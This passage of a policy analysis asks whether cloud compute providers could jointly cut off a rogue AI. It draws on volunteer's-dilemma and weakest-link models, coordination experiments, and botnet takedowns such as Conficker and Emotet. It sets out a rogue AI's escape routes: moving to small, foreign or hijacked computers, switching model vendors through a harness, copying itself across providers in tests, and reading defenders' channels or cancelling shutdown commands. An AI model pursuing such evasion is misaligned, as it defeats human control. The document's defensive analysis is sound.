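Suppose each provider has a 95% chance of cutting off the AI in time, and that providers fail independently of one another. The chance that all of them act in time is then 0.95 raised to the number of providers, which is about 86% for three providers, 77% for five and 36% for twenty. For a group of twenty to reach 95%, each provider would have to fail only about once in 390 incidents, instead of once in 20.

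In practice, some failures would have a common cause. Suppose all the providers scan for the AI with the same program, and in 3% of incidents the program misses it everywhere. If each provider still succeeds in 95% of incidents overall, then about 2% of the time it fails for a separate reason, such as an engineer not answering the phone. The table shows the chance that all the providers act in this case and in the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together.

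| Providers | Independent failures | Partly shared failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Sharing the program helps because it concentrates the providers' failures in fewer incidents, so more incidents have no failure at all. But it also makes total failure far more likely. Five independent providers would all miss the AI in about one in three million incidents, while five that share the program would all miss it in about 3%. This difference matters a great deal if a partial cutoff is worth something, but not in a strict weakest-link task, where four successes out of five are as useless as none.

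Providers can also all make the same mistake, in addition to each provider's ordinary 5% risk of failure. Suppose that in one incident in ten, the AI's developer wrongly tells every provider that the strange activity is an authorised test, and they all believe it. The chance that all of them act in time then falls from 0.77 to 0.70 with five providers, and from 0.36 to 0.32 with twenty.

For best-shot tasks, it helps if the providers use different methods. If five providers each have a 50% chance of finding a signature by their own methods, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If they all use the same method, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance is only 50%. This is a reason for providers to search separately, even if they later scan with the same signature.

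### The chance that nobody volunteers

The danger in a best-shot task is that every company leaves it to another. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled this as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody. Each player would rather somebody else volunteered, but they all lose if nobody does. He compared it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described among bystanders to an emergency. Diekmann (1993) also applied the game to Olson's privileged groups when two or more members could each provide the good alone. Provider A would be in this position if B had as much to lose as A did.

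Suppose each of N players gains U if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses K, which is less than U. The players choose at the same time, without an agreement. Let q be the probability that any one player does not volunteer.

A player who volunteers gets U − K, whatever the others do. A player who doesn't volunteer gets U unless all N − 1 others also hold back, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Its average gain is therefore U × (1 − q^(N−1)). Players will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, so

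U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)).

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U, and therefore q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N players hold back is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

If producing a signature costs each provider one tenth of what it would gain, K/U is 0.1. With two providers, each holds back 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody volunteers is 1%. With five, each holds back 56% of the time, and the chance that nobody volunteers is about 6%. With twenty, that chance is about 9%, and it stays below 10% for a group of any size. Going from five providers to twenty does much less harm here than in the weakest-link case, where it cut the chance of success from 77% to 36%.

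The cost of producing a signature matters more than the number of companies. If producing one cost each company nine tenths of what it was worth to that company, the chance that nobody would volunteer to do it would be 81% with two companies and 88% with five. A provider that already has the AI's weights file on a readable disk can fingerprint it for almost nothing, so the problem nearly disappears for that task, but it is more serious for a signature that takes specialists weeks to find.

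The random choices also waste effort. When the cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit, an average of 2.2 companies out of five do work that only one needed to do. On average, each company ends up no better off than if it had always volunteered. Naming one company in advance, perhaps by a monthly rota, would prevent both the duplicated work and the cases where nobody acts. In Diekmann's game, every outcome with exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, but players usually can't reach one without coordination. If companies can see whether a rival has started, they must instead decide how long to wait for somebody else while the delay harms everyone. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses this choice.

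Some people like to be the volunteer. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), every member of a group but one received a $10 bonus. Any member with a bonus could offer to give up $1 or $4 so that the one without would get most of a bonus too, and the experimenters took the money only from the first to volunteer. The paper estimates that between 15% and 36% of people preferred to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid.

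If one member in five is eager to volunteer, the chance that a group includes at least one such member is 67% for a group of five and 99% for a group of twenty. This would reverse Diekmann's result that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. Security teams may be similarly eager, since they like getting credit for discovering a new threat. Bergstrom and colleagues add that eager volunteers can't solve the problem when a task needs widespread participation, as a simultaneous cutoff would.

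### Experiments with the weakest link

Groups often fail at weakest-link tasks even when every member would be better off if they all did their best. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) demonstrated this with what is now called the minimum-effort game. Each participant chose a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, without talking to the others. Their pay went up as the lowest number in the group rose and went down as their own number rose.

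*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that each participant received $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A participant who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 received only $0.10.

In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. Within ten rounds, 72% of the participants had moved to 1. But of the 14 pairs who played together repeatedly, 12 settled on 7. Crawford also reports that when people changed partners every round, their choices drifted without any clear trend. So a small group wasn't enough by itself, and keeping the same partner seems to have mattered too.

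The large groups understood the game. When the experimenters made high numbers free to choose, 96% of the participants chose 7 by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, most of them returned to 1.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several such experiments. The table shows how many groups had reached the best or worst outcome by the fifth round.

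| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the drop in success comes when a group grows from two members to three, so the three largest clouds may not coordinate easily even though there are only three of them.

The payments help explain the drop. Compared with choosing 1, a participant who chooses 7 gains $0.60 if everybody else does the same and loses $0.60 if anybody chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore makes sense only if there is a better than even chance that all the others will too. In a pair, the partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 16, each of the other 15 has to be about 95% likely to do so, which is a lot to assume about strangers.

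Weber found that a group can avoid this failure by starting small. He began with pairs, let them settle on a high number, and then added people, nearly always one at a time, until each group had 12. In nine sessions, the newcomers knew the lowest number from every earlier round. Three of these groups were still at 7 when they reached 12 members, one held at 5, and another at 3. The lowest number fell to 1 in all five groups that started with 12 members. In the three groups where newcomers weren't told about earlier rounds, it also fell to 1 by the time they had eight members.

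The method is unreliable, since three of the nine informed groups had fallen to 1 by the time they reached full size. There were also few groups to compare, and when Weber treated each one as a single observation, the advantage of informed growth was only weakly significant. In a related experiment, four participants acted as managers and decided how fast their groups grew. All four went too fast, and the lowest number dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that held at 6 and 7.

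*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants could leave a group or merge it with another, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that made the maximum effort. These large groups grew from small "seed" groups whose members did not panic when someone occasionally made less effort, and people who were doubtful at first came to follow the same norm.

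Unlike most of these participants, providers can talk to each other, sign agreements and rehearse. Weber notes that communication helps small groups, but that large ones still find coordination difficult. His results suggest that two providers should practise together first, then admit others one at a time and show them the record of earlier exercises. This would take months or years, so providers would have to do it before a rogue AI appeared.

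### Where a rogue AI could go next

So far, we have assumed a fixed number of providers. But if every provider in the group cuts off a rogue AI, it can still look for processors elsewhere.

Smaller clouds are the most obvious place to look. Epoch AI attributes a "significant minority" of the world's AI computing power to owners that are not large clouds, leading AI developers or Chinese companies, but it has no complete breakdown of these owners. The five largest owners, which hold 71% of the world total, therefore couldn't easily list everyone else they would need to invite.

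A group's share can also rise while the capacity outside it grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If companies outside the five held 37% of the stock at the start of that year, as they did in early 2024, their capacity more than doubled even though their share fell to 29%.

To show how much the group's share matters, we assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and a rogue AI that could quickly rent or steal 1% of the compute outside the group. The 1% is illustrative, and the real figure would depend on how full the smaller data centres were and how carefully they checked new customers.

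| Share held by the group | Capacity outside it | Within the AI's reach | Enough for 200? | Enough for 10,000? | Enough for 50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 5,800,000 | 58,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 99% | 200,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No | No |

Raising the group's share of the world's capacity from 71% to 99% stops an AI that needs 10,000 processors, but not one that needs 200. To stop the smaller one, the group would have to hold more than 99.9%. Whether a cutoff succeeds therefore depends on how the AI's needs compare with the capacity it can still reach, which is hard to judge from the group's share alone.

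Some AI systems need even less hardware. In the tests by Air and colleagues, small models with publicly available weights ran on one or two processors, though the most capable models may need far more. After the researchers told it to copy itself, one of the small models did so from machine to machine across several providers on three continents, without further human help. The researchers had deliberately left the target machines with weak security, so the tests don't show how well the model would do against ordinary defences.

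A rogue AI could also run on foreign providers' computers. An agreement among American clouds wouldn't cover the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own. A Chinese provider might well want to remove a rogue AI for its own reasons, but someone would first have to send the provider a warning that it believed.

The AI could also run on hijacked machines, including personal computers, where no compute provider can switch it off. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing these copies through their internet addresses or by recognising AI-written text, but warn that finding them all could be effectively impossible. For an AI that has spread this widely, they suggest researching extreme measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid. Personal computers are slow and poorly connected, so a small model could run on them much more easily than a large one.

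Finally, a rogue AI agent may not need its own copy of a model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY in September 2026 that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model its memory and instructions. If OpenAI cuts the agent off, the harness can connect to a model from Anthropic, then to one hosted by Amazon or Google, and then to a Chinese one. He said the harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere.

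Cutting off such an agent requires every company that sells access to models to refuse it, and these companies only partly overlap with those that own the processors. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. That may be right, but an agent that switches companies still needs an account and a means of payment at each one, and the new model may refuse instructions that the old one followed.

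### What the AI would still lose

A cutoff can greatly weaken a rogue AI even if some processors remain within its reach. Suppose the AI runs 1,000 copies of itself on large clouds, with eight processors per copy, and finds only 200 processors elsewhere after the cutoff. It can then run only 25 copies, which leaves it a fortieth of its former workforce for tasks such as committing fraud or searching companies' networks for weaknesses.

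Training a large model requires thousands of processors with very fast connections between them, and the same number scattered over dozens of small clouds would be a poor substitute. An AI confined to small clouds could therefore be unable to train a more capable successor, even if it had enough machines to survive. It might also have to switch to a smaller model, although this isn't always a great loss. In tests by Air and colleagues, one newer small model succeeded in copying itself more often than an older, larger one.

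Moving is also risky for the AI. It has to open new accounts, pay for them and transfer its weights, and someone could notice it at each step. If the large providers have already published a signature for the AI, even a small provider may recognise it when it arrives.

Removing every copy of the AI by denying it computing power thus requires every provider to act. If the aim is to limit what the AI can do, the providers' efforts largely add up. Suppose the AI has 200 processors at each of five providers, and each provider has an independent 95% chance of acting in time. On average, the AI loses 950 of its 1,000 processors, but there is a 23% chance that at least one provider fails to act in time, leaving the AI with at least 200 processors.

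Those 200 might be enough for the AI to rebuild. How much the delay helps depends on whether anyone uses the time to find the remaining copies, and whether the AI can regain processors faster than providers find and close its accounts.

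## What do joint operations against botnets show?

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Companies and police forces have worked together against botnets since at least 2008. Their task resembles the one compute providers would face against a rogue AI, because in both cases several organisations, some of them competitors, try to cut an opponent off from something it needs before it finds a substitute.

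### What a takedown has to cut

A malicious program on an infected computer usually runs without the owner noticing. It periodically contacts the attacker's command server for instructions, such as to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. If the program always contacted the same server, the company hosting it could disable the botnet by unplugging the server. Attackers therefore have the program look up a domain name, such as example.com, which they can quickly point to a new server.

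Registries control these names. Each registry keeps the list of all names with a certain ending, such as .com or .info, and a non-profit, ICANN, coordinates the registries worldwide. A registry can block a name so that the attacker can't buy it, or give it to defenders, who often point it to a "sinkhole", a server of their own that receives the infected machines' requests and logs where they come from. A takedown is a coordinated operation to seize or disable an attacker's servers, domains or accounts. It leaves the machines infected, but the attacker can no longer reach them.

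Some botnets have no central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes instructions to them. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen explain in *MoZombie* that defenders normally look for choke points, and that attackers decentralise their botnets so that disrupting them takes too much effort to be practical. The peer-to-peer version of the Zeus botnet, which had about 200,000 machines at its peak, also had a backup. A machine that lost touch with the others could generate a list of domain names and try to contact those. To cut the machines off, defenders would have had to block both routes.

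### The Conficker Working Group

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes one such effort in unusual detail. The report was commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and draws on interviews with 15 participants. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but by one estimate 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Nearly everyone who studied the worm thought it infected more than five million machines.

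Every day, the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 random-looking domain names and checked them for new instructions. Its author could generate the same list and needed to register only one of the names. Researchers soon worked out how to generate the list too, but they had to block all 250. They couldn't use a domain they controlled to make the worm delete itself, because it accepted only files with the author's cryptographic signature.

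The security firm FireEye had already tried to block a botnet's names in this way. In late 2008, after the authorities disconnected the command servers of Srizbi, a large spam botnet, FireEye registered the names that Srizbi's machines would try next. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and Srizbi's operators regained control.

The defence against Conficker began the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's chronology of the response, reports that a small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering about 500 domain names a day at its own expense. A few other companies contributed, but participants still considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable". In Olson's terms, blocking the names was a public good, and no member gained enough from it to pay for it alone. The solution was to lower the cost, with ICANN waiving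 its fees and the registries starting to block the names themselves.

The first version of Conficker used domain names with only five endings, and three companies (Verisign, Neustar and Afilias) managed all five. A second version, released in late December, added three more endings, including China's. Participants had worried about getting China's help, but the Chinese authorities agreed to help soon after a public holiday ended.

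The group set up a mailing list on 28 January 2009 and met in Atlanta on 3 February. By 12 February, when Microsoft announced the partnership, it had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. About a dozen people made the main decisions. Microsoft's representative led them at first, mostly because Microsoft had fixed the flaw Conficker exploited, and Neustar's took over later. Neither could give anyone orders, and the group had no court order or government mandate, so it depended on what the registries were willing to do.

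Conficker's author responded within four days, releasing a variant on 16 February that could receive updates without using a domain name. Conficker C, a more thorough rewrite, followed later that month. It was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, with more than 110 different endings, most of them belonging to countries. Infected machines could also update each other directly.

The group had less than three weeks to bring in registries from over 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency, and Piscitello reports that some of its contact details for them were wrong. Some registries wanted a court order before they would block anything, and Piscitello points out that even one day's delay can hamper a response when the list of names changes daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Most registries cooperated in the end, although a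 few said their national rules didn't allow it.

Each machine infected with Conficker C would try only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so a name the defenders missed would reach about 1% of the machines that day. A missed name from the older lists could reach almost every machine that was online. Each mistake would therefore do less damage at first, but the defenders had 200 times as many names to block, and an updated machine could pass the update on to others.

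The most damaging mistakes happened before Conficker C's new list of names came into use. Some machines updated to Conficker C on 5 March, and more did so after the working group failed to register names for 10 and 17 March. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another, and blames mainly human error. At 500 names a day, the working group would have had to block about 16,500 names between its public announcement and 17 March. Even with three misses, it blocked more than 99.9% of them, but Conficker's author still updated nearly a million machines.

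On 1 April, the group blocked every name and nothing happened. A week later, the author sent out another version through the peer-to-peer connections, which the registries couldn't block. This version installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for the fake product.

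So the defenders lost control of some of the machines, while millions with the older versions stayed cut off. Members of the group considered this their main success, since nobody ever used Conficker for the large attack they had feared. It is uncertain how much credit they deserve. The Rendon Group notes that Conficker's author didn't seem to have tried very hard, and that the publicity may have scared him or her away.

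The group did much worse at removing the worm from people's computers, an effort some members called an "absolute failure". Six years later, Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected. Several countries had set up centres to help internet providers warn their customers, but these had no visible effect on the clean-up rate. Owners seemed to remove Conficker even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus.

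Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers didn't think it was worth contacting customers whose computers belonged to a botnet without a controller. Contacting them costs the provider money, while an attack from their computers would mostly hurt other people. Compute providers have the same weak incentive to act when a rogue AI harms only outsiders.

Blocking domain names also affected bystanders. Conficker's list for 13 March included a domain name belonging to Southwest Airlines, so the airline risked a flood of requests from millions of infected computers. It redirected the domain name to the group's sinkhole. The group also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, but restored them quickly.

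### GameOver Zeus, TrickBot and Emotet

In June 2014, the FBI led foreign police forces and security companies in an operation against the GameOver Zeus botnet. Under US court orders, they disrupted its peer-to-peer network and took over its backup domain names at the same time. The following month, the Justice Department told a court that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. By then, a new version had appeared that relied on generated domain names instead of peer-to-peer connections. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown.

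In October 2020, Microsoft led an operation against TrickBot, a botnet that stole passwords and sold access to infected computers, often to ransomware gangs. Microsoft obtained a US civil court order and worked with a handful of security and telecommunications companies. Within about ten days, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including 58 of the 59 that TrickBot's operators had set up in response. Microsoft's figures don't measure how many victims the operation protected.

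Police seized TrickBot servers in May 2024, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*, but TrickBot survived and was among the targets again in May 2025, according to Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. Bumblebee, another program that gives criminals initial access to a network, was also targeted both times. Either its operators rebuilt it within a year, or the first operation left part of it running.

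In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers. The police then used Emotet's own update system to send those computers a file that removed the malware in April. Its operators brought it back in November by reinstalling it through computers that another botnet, TrickBot, still controlled. The failure to shut down TrickBot completely therefore helped to revive Emotet.

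### Operation Endgame and the takedowns of 2025 and 2026

Since 2024, European and North American police forces have run Operation Endgame, a series of attacks on the services that criminals rent from one another, rather than on one botnet at a time. Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for cooperation between prosecutors, coordinate the operation. Fortune (2024) reports that the first phase involved seven countries and led to four arrests.

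| Phase | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Over 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 |

The November 2025 figures come from TechRepublic's *Europol Leads Major Strike on Global Cybercrime Infrastructure*, and those for June 2026 from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). They show how much work the police did but are a poor measure of lasting damage, because a criminal can rent a replacement server cheaply. A list of stolen passwords or an experienced programmer is harder to replace. In June 2026, the authorities also recovered 27 million sets of stolen data, which at least lets them warn the victims.

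Eight countries took part in the June 2026 phase. *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (Witts, 2026) lists Microsoft, ESET, IBM X-Force, BitSight and Proofpoint among the private partners. CyberInsider reports that ESET found 53 separate groups of servers running Amadey and 73 running StealC, two of the targeted programs. Individual customers ran these servers themselves and shared no system whose loss would have stopped them all, so the authorities had to find each group separately.

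In March 2026, the US Justice Department, with a court's permission, disrupted the command servers of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together the botnets had infected at least three million devices, such as routers, web cameras and video recorders. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) lists 15 companies that assisted the investigation, including the compute providers Amazon Web Services, Google, Oracle and DigitalOcean. Canadian and German authorities pursued the suspected operators.

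These companies compete for customers but helped with the same case. However, a court authorised the operation and the Justice Department led it, while the companies helped to trace the botnets. The case is therefore good evidence that providers will share information with the police, but weaker evidence that they could agree on a simultaneous cutoff by themselves. HotHardware's *Feds Dismantle Botnets That Launched The Largest DDoS Attacks Ever Recorded* also warns that other criminals have already copied Kimwolf's way of reaching devices behind home routers.

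Some recent operations had even fewer leading participants. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, reports on a July operation led by only the FBI and Google. It targeted a proxy network, which hides where traffic comes from by passing it through other people's devices.

On 31 August 2026, the US led an operation against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had run for 23 years and had up to a million machines at its peak. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took part, as did the security firm CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that had also helped against Conficker. *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that investigators redirected the infected computers' traffic to a sinkhole. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after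 23-year run*, attributes Sality's long run to its peer-to-peer design, which had protected it from earlier attempts to disrupt the whole network.

The Sality figures also show that counting internet addresses can overstate the size of a botnet. Investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to Sality, eleven times its peak number of machines. Asghari and colleagues explain that many internet providers change a computer's address from time to time, so a count of addresses can be about ten times too high within days. A fall in the number of addresses may therefore be partly due to a shorter counting period.

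The newest case is Gootloader, a program that criminals used to get other malware onto victims' computers. The U.S. Department of Justice published *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) on 12 November. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that the authorities removed the program from more than 100 servers and seized US domain names. The authorities blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. It is too early to know whether Gootloader or Sality will recover.

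### What group size explains

The table compares seven of these operations. The planning groups were small, but their members ranged from individual volunteers to national police forces.

| Operation | Leaders and main partners | Legal authority | First effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | About a dozen people; Microsoft led, then Neustar | Consent of the registries | Millions of machines cut off | Author updated nearly a million |
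| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | FBI, foreign police, security firms | US court orders | 31% fewer infections in about a month | New version the next month |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Microsoft and a few companies | US civil court order | 94% of known servers disabled | Still a target in 2025 |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police in eight countries | Criminal investigations | Police controlled the servers | Back after ten months |
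| Four device botnets, March 2026 | US, Canada, Germany; at least 15 companies helped | US court order | Command servers disrupted | Others copied the method |
| Endgame, June 2026 | Eight countries, Europol, Eurojust | Criminal investigations | 326 servers and 142 domains disabled | Too early to know |
| Sality, August 2026 | US, three other countries, two private partners | Law enforcement operation | Traffic sent to a sinkhole | Too early to know |

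Preparation time also varied. The Conficker group needed 15 days from its first mailing list to its first complete block, while investigators spent years preparing for Sality. The Conficker group could start quickly because the registries already controlled the domain names and nobody had to wait for a court. Sality had no list of names that a few companies could block.

These operations offer some support for Olson's view of small groups. A dozen people who mostly knew each other organised the Conficker response in days, and Microsoft, whose customers had the most to lose, took the lead. But there is no similar operation with a large planning group for comparison. GameOver Zeus, TrickBot and Emotet also all came back after operations by small groups, so a small core doesn't guarantee a lasting result.

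The number of organisations that had to carry out the plan seems to matter more than the number that drew it up. Against the first version of Conficker, the core group that planned the response needed three registry companies to carry it out. Against Conficker C, it needed more than a hundred registries, and keeping the core group small did not reduce that number. As in other weakest-link tasks, Conficker's author could look for the one registry that failed to do its part.

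If each of 110 registries independently had a 99% chance of blocking all its names on a given day, the chance that they all succeeded would be only 33%. Yet the group blocked every name on 1 April, probably in part because its members checked the lists again just before the names came into use. Later that spring, an error in the group's database caused it to miss several names, but people double-checking the lists found them, and the group registered them at the last moment. A few people looking for mistakes can therefore make a large operation more reliable, if there is time to correct them.

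The core also had to stay small while the wider group grew. By late March, the Conficker mailing list had at least 300 people on it, which made it too unwieldy for major decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into teams for tasks such as analysing the worm, registering domain names and running the sinkhole, and the core got a separate list. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed approved of the change, and several said they should have made it sooner, although some leaders lost track of what the teams were doing.

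Working out how Conficker generated domain names, unlike blocking them, was a best-shot task, meaning that only one team had to succeed. The research institute SRI published an important analysis before any of its staff had joined the group. If the analysis had taken six months, the registries' willingness to help would have been useless.

Relying on a few experts makes it harder to handle more than one emergency at once. One participant estimated that 80% to 90% of the people in the Conficker group would turn up in any similar effort. The overlap made it easier for them to trust each other, but many were volunteers with full-time jobs, and several mentioned burnout. When the interviewer asked whether they could have handled two threats of this size at once, one said yes and another said there was no chance. A third thought this situation had already occurred, and that Zeus had grown so large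 because everybody was busy with Conficker.

Nearly all the country registries agreed to keep blocking domain names until the end of 2009, but some then refused to continue against Conficker C. They had spent staff time on a task that brought no income, and some still doubted that it was legal. A large group that forms in a crisis may therefore shrink once the crisis becomes routine.

Even this mixed record probably makes joint operations look better than they are. Police forces and companies announce a takedown when it succeeds, but have less reason to publicise an attempt they abandoned or a botnet that came back. FireEye's failure against Srizbi is known partly because a later group learned from it. Organisers also choose botnets they think they can disrupt, so the hardest targets may never appear in the record.

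### How far the comparison with a rogue AI holds

Rogue AIs and botnets both depend on infrastructure that other people own. Conficker's author needed domain names and a rogue AI needs processors, and a few large companies control much of the supply of each. Both opponents can also react. Conficker's author responded to the public announcement within four days, then spread the names over so many registries that the defenders had to organise a much larger group. A rogue AI that lost its accounts at the hyperscalers could similarly spread to dozens of small clouds, perhaps within hours.

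Botnet takedowns work by separating the attacker from the infected machines. A machine infected with Conficker could keep infecting others after it lost contact with the worm's author, but it received no instructions on what to attack. The biggest difference with a rogue AI is that each copy makes its own decisions, so a copy that loses contact with the others can keep working as long as it has processors. To stop it, the provider has to shut down the machine it runs on.

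Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet made up of routers and similar devices, is a much simpler case of a program that kept spreading after its controllers were gone. In late 2023, somebody sent its machines a "kill switch", a file that stopped the malware and took its place. Nobody has established whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent it. Almost two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. The remaining devices had kept finding and infecting new ones through the same flaws.

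Arrests are also less useful against a rogue AI than against a botnet. Several members of the Conficker group believed that only the police could end a botnet permanently, because its author can always start again. In 2011, the FBI and foreign police arrested several people connected with the fake antivirus business. A rogue AI may have human helpers whom the police can arrest, but the AI could carry on without them.

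Compute providers have a major advantage over the Conficker group because they own the machines they rent out. Conficker survived for years because the computers it infected belonged to millions of people who didn't know about it or didn't care. If a rogue AI rents 200 processors at Google, Google can wipe all of them without asking other owners. Providers would lose this advantage if the AI moved to hijacked personal computers, where they would face the same clean-up problem as the Conficker group.

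Blocking a domain name is also a much smaller sacrifice than shutting down machines. Most of Conficker's names were random strings of letters that no customer wanted, so a registry that blocked them had to pay for staff time but rarely upset anyone. A provider that suspends a large account loses the rent and may stop a real business from operating. Some registries gave up even though they had little to lose, so providers might abandon a long, expensive cutoff sooner.

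Defenders would also have less time against a rogue AI. Conficker C's code contained the date its new domain list would come into use, so the defenders knew they had until 1 April, which gave them several weeks to explain the problem to registries that had never heard of them. A rogue AI is unlikely to give such notice, and if a court needs even one day to approve a shutdown, the AI can use that day to copy itself elsewhere.

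Finally, the defenders' own computers may not be safe. When the Conficker group worried about eavesdroppers, it could move its discussions to a smaller mailing list. A rogue AI that had broken into a provider's internal systems might read that list too, alter the logs investigators rely on, or cancel the command to shut it down. The core group would then need phones and computers that don't depend on any member's cloud, and would have to set them up before the AI appeared.

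## What do joint responses to software flaws show?

Researchers sometimes find a software flaw before any criminal does. Companies can then prepare a defence together in secret, whereas with a botnet they are reacting to an attacker who has already struck. Compute providers might also prepare together in secret if one of them quietly spotted a rogue AI.

### How an embargo works

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to run their own code on someone else's computer. Developers fix it by releasing a patch, an update that users have to install. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developers privately and gives them time to write the patch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder by convention publishes the details after 90 days or, if the developers release a patch sooner, about 45 days after the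 patch.

An embargo is an agreed period in which a few companies know of a flaw and prepare fixes before anyone tells the public. Whoever finds the flaw normally tells the program's developers first. The developers may then tell companies that build the program into their own products, and large hosting companies that can shield many customers at once. Most users and smaller hosts learn of the flaw from the public announcement, at the same time as attackers.

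A secret stays secret only if every company that knows it keeps it, so a small group has an advantage. If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five companies and 63% with a hundred.

Companies outside the circle are at a disadvantage because they start work only when the members have finished. They may then have very little time, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch changed. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) mentions that attackers needed less than 48 hours to do this with a set of VMware updates. The US government had set up the Board to study major cyber incidents.

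### A flaw too widespread to keep secret

Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In 2013, the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j fetch data from an address contained in a log message. They didn't realise the address could belong to an attacker. If a website logged every failed login, for example, an attacker could type a specially written line into the username box, and Log4j would fetch the attacker's code and run it. The flaw became known as Log4Shell.

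An engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache about the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021, with a working demonstration. Apache decided an embargo would be impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. It also develops its software in public, so anyone could see the work on the fix from 29 November. On 6 December it posted a test version of the corrected program, without a security warning.

Three days later, the engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, had posted a partly redacted screenshot of an attack. The Board suspects that the firm, or someone connected to it, found the flaw by studying the test version, but couldn't verify this. Apache released its official patch earlier than planned, on 10 December.

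One company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable computers within two hours of publication, and five days later Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, saw 400 attempted attacks per second. The Board found no sign of attacks before 9 December except for two days of activity from 1 December that looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration. Attackers seem to have overlooked a fix that had been public for ten days.

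Companies and governments then cooperated on a very large scale. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had recently created a group to share information with industry, and its members gave CISA 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them. CISA set up shared chat channels and a public list of vulnerable products, and outside researchers helped fill in the list. No small group could have compiled it, because Apache has no record of who uses its software.

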